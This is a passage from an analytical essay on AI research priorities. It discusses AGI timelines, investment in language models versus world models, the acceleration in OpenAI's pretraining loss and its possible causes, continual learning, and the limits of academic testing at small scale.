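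By October 2026 Hassabis expected general AI in two to three years, meaning 2028 or 2029 according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). The forum post had already argued that such short forecasts fit badly with a list of unsolved problems, and suggested forecasting each problem separately. If five breakthroughs each had an independent 70% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of all five arriving in time would be only about 17%. But the chances may not be independent, because reward training improved mathematics, programming and tool use together, and one new method might likewise solve several of the remaining problems.

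### Where the money went

Investors have put most of their money into language models and the agents built on them. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, and Anthropic announced a $13 billion round that September. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, announced a raise of more than $1 billion the same month. LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion for world models. For comparison, The Paper (澎湃新闻) reports that Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company Hassabis runs, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026.

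These figures give the neglect argument some support. Suppose each doubling of spending on a field brings the same gain, so spending x produces a benefit of v·ln(x), where v measures how promising the field is. The next dollar then adds v/x. If we take the rounds as rough totals, with $53 billion for language models and $1 billion for world models, the next dollar does more good in world models unless language models are at least 53 times as promising.

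The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. Much of the $53 billion goes to serving users rather than research, so the gap in research spending is smaller. If language models develop good world models simply by being scaled up, v for the separate effort could be close to zero. Investors also care about revenue, and the Stanford panel found that even mainstream AI "is not yet paying its way".

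### How much the pretraining curve shows

The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated from OpenAI's figures is the best recent evidence that pretraining still has room to improve. The perplexity of OpenAI's models on the company's own code fell by about 2% a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 14% a year since. The multiple depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

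The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. One possible cause is a change in how models split text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 200, its loss per token is 0.8 when the passage is split into 250 tokens and 1.0 when it is split into 200 longer ones, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI changed its method of splitting text with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer and the figures don't correct for this, the change would have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look larger, but it wouldn't explain why loss has fallen so quickly since.

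OpenAI may also have been catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Two years of research then produced results at about the same time, and OpenAI had spare computation for larger runs. On this account, the ratio is so high partly because the earlier line was so flat. Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, fits this explanation fairly well. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 and that its acceleration this year is less clear. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

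Better prediction does not necessarily make a system more capable. METR found no matching break in two indexes that combine many capability tests. Three of its researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by writing a longer chain of thought, and that improving this skill can raise scores when loss hardly changes. Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provide some support for this. Its capability index for leading models has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

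In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, reinforcement learning mostly improves the skills it is used to train. None of these measures shows what pretraining contributes to causal or physical skill. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants the same loss plotted against training computation, which would at least separate the benefits of size from those of better methods.

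### Memory and continual learning

Hassabis and the AAAI panel both count continual learning and memory among the gaps in current AI. These are the main alternatives to reasoning, causality, embodiment and goal formation for researchers deciding what to work on. Continual learning is difficult partly because training a network on something new can damage what it already knows, even when it has enough capacity for both.

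A tiny network predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 2. Training on A moves the weights equally, to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 0. Training on B alone then moves w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1, because x₂ is zero. The network now outputs 1 on task A instead of 2. Yet w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2 would solve both tasks, and mixing old examples of A into the training on B would find those weights. A large model's training data is far too big to repeat in full every time the model learns something new, so researchers have to find out which examples to repeat or which weights to protect.

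The alternative is to keep the weights fixed and give the model a written memory. This has already produced large gains with little effort. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better at the ARC-AGI-3 games once it had access to more of its earlier work, and so did GPT-6 Astra at the ACED repairs. Few changes to a model's design have produced comparable gains on tasks that were new to the model.

Those tasks lasted hours, but an assistant may have to work for months. According to Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), Hassabis argued in June 2026 that a long context, which lets a model take in a large amount of text at once, is not enough, and that agents also need to consolidate memories without forgetting. Notes also suit some lessons better than others. A household robot can write down that the valve under the sink closes the wrong way, but not easily how hard to grip a wet glass.

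A fair comparison would give two copies of a model the same job for several months, one with only notes and the other with notes and regular weight updates. If the copy with only notes did as well on new problems in that job, continual learning would be a poor priority for office work, though it might still matter for robots. Regular weight updates can also make a model drift away from the version its developer tested.

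### What universities can test

According to AAAI's report, more and more researchers work in companies, where the necessary hardware is easier to get. Universities therefore can't usually test an idea on the largest models, and small tests can mislead. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% of computation in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A university that tried it only at the smaller size would probably drop it. Built-in causal structure may do the opposite, helping a small model a great deal and a large one hardly at all.

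One remedy is to test an idea at several sizes and measure how its benefit changes, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did for symmetric networks that predict forces between atoms. A benefit that grows with size gives a company a reason to pay for a larger trial. Small models are also enough for many controlled experiments, such as testing whether reward training teaches new abilities or whether a model can learn from problems it writes itself. Yue's and Zhao's groups studied those questions mostly with models of 32 billion weights or fewer.

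Companies are better placed than academics to run the largest training experiments and collect robot data, but they have less reason to publish results that would help a competitor or undermine their own strategy. Academic researchers have interests too, since a finding that only scale matters would leave them with little to do. These interests are a reason to be equally careful with the AAAI survey, in which two thirds of respondents were academics, and with company leaders who say their own methods are nearly sufficient.
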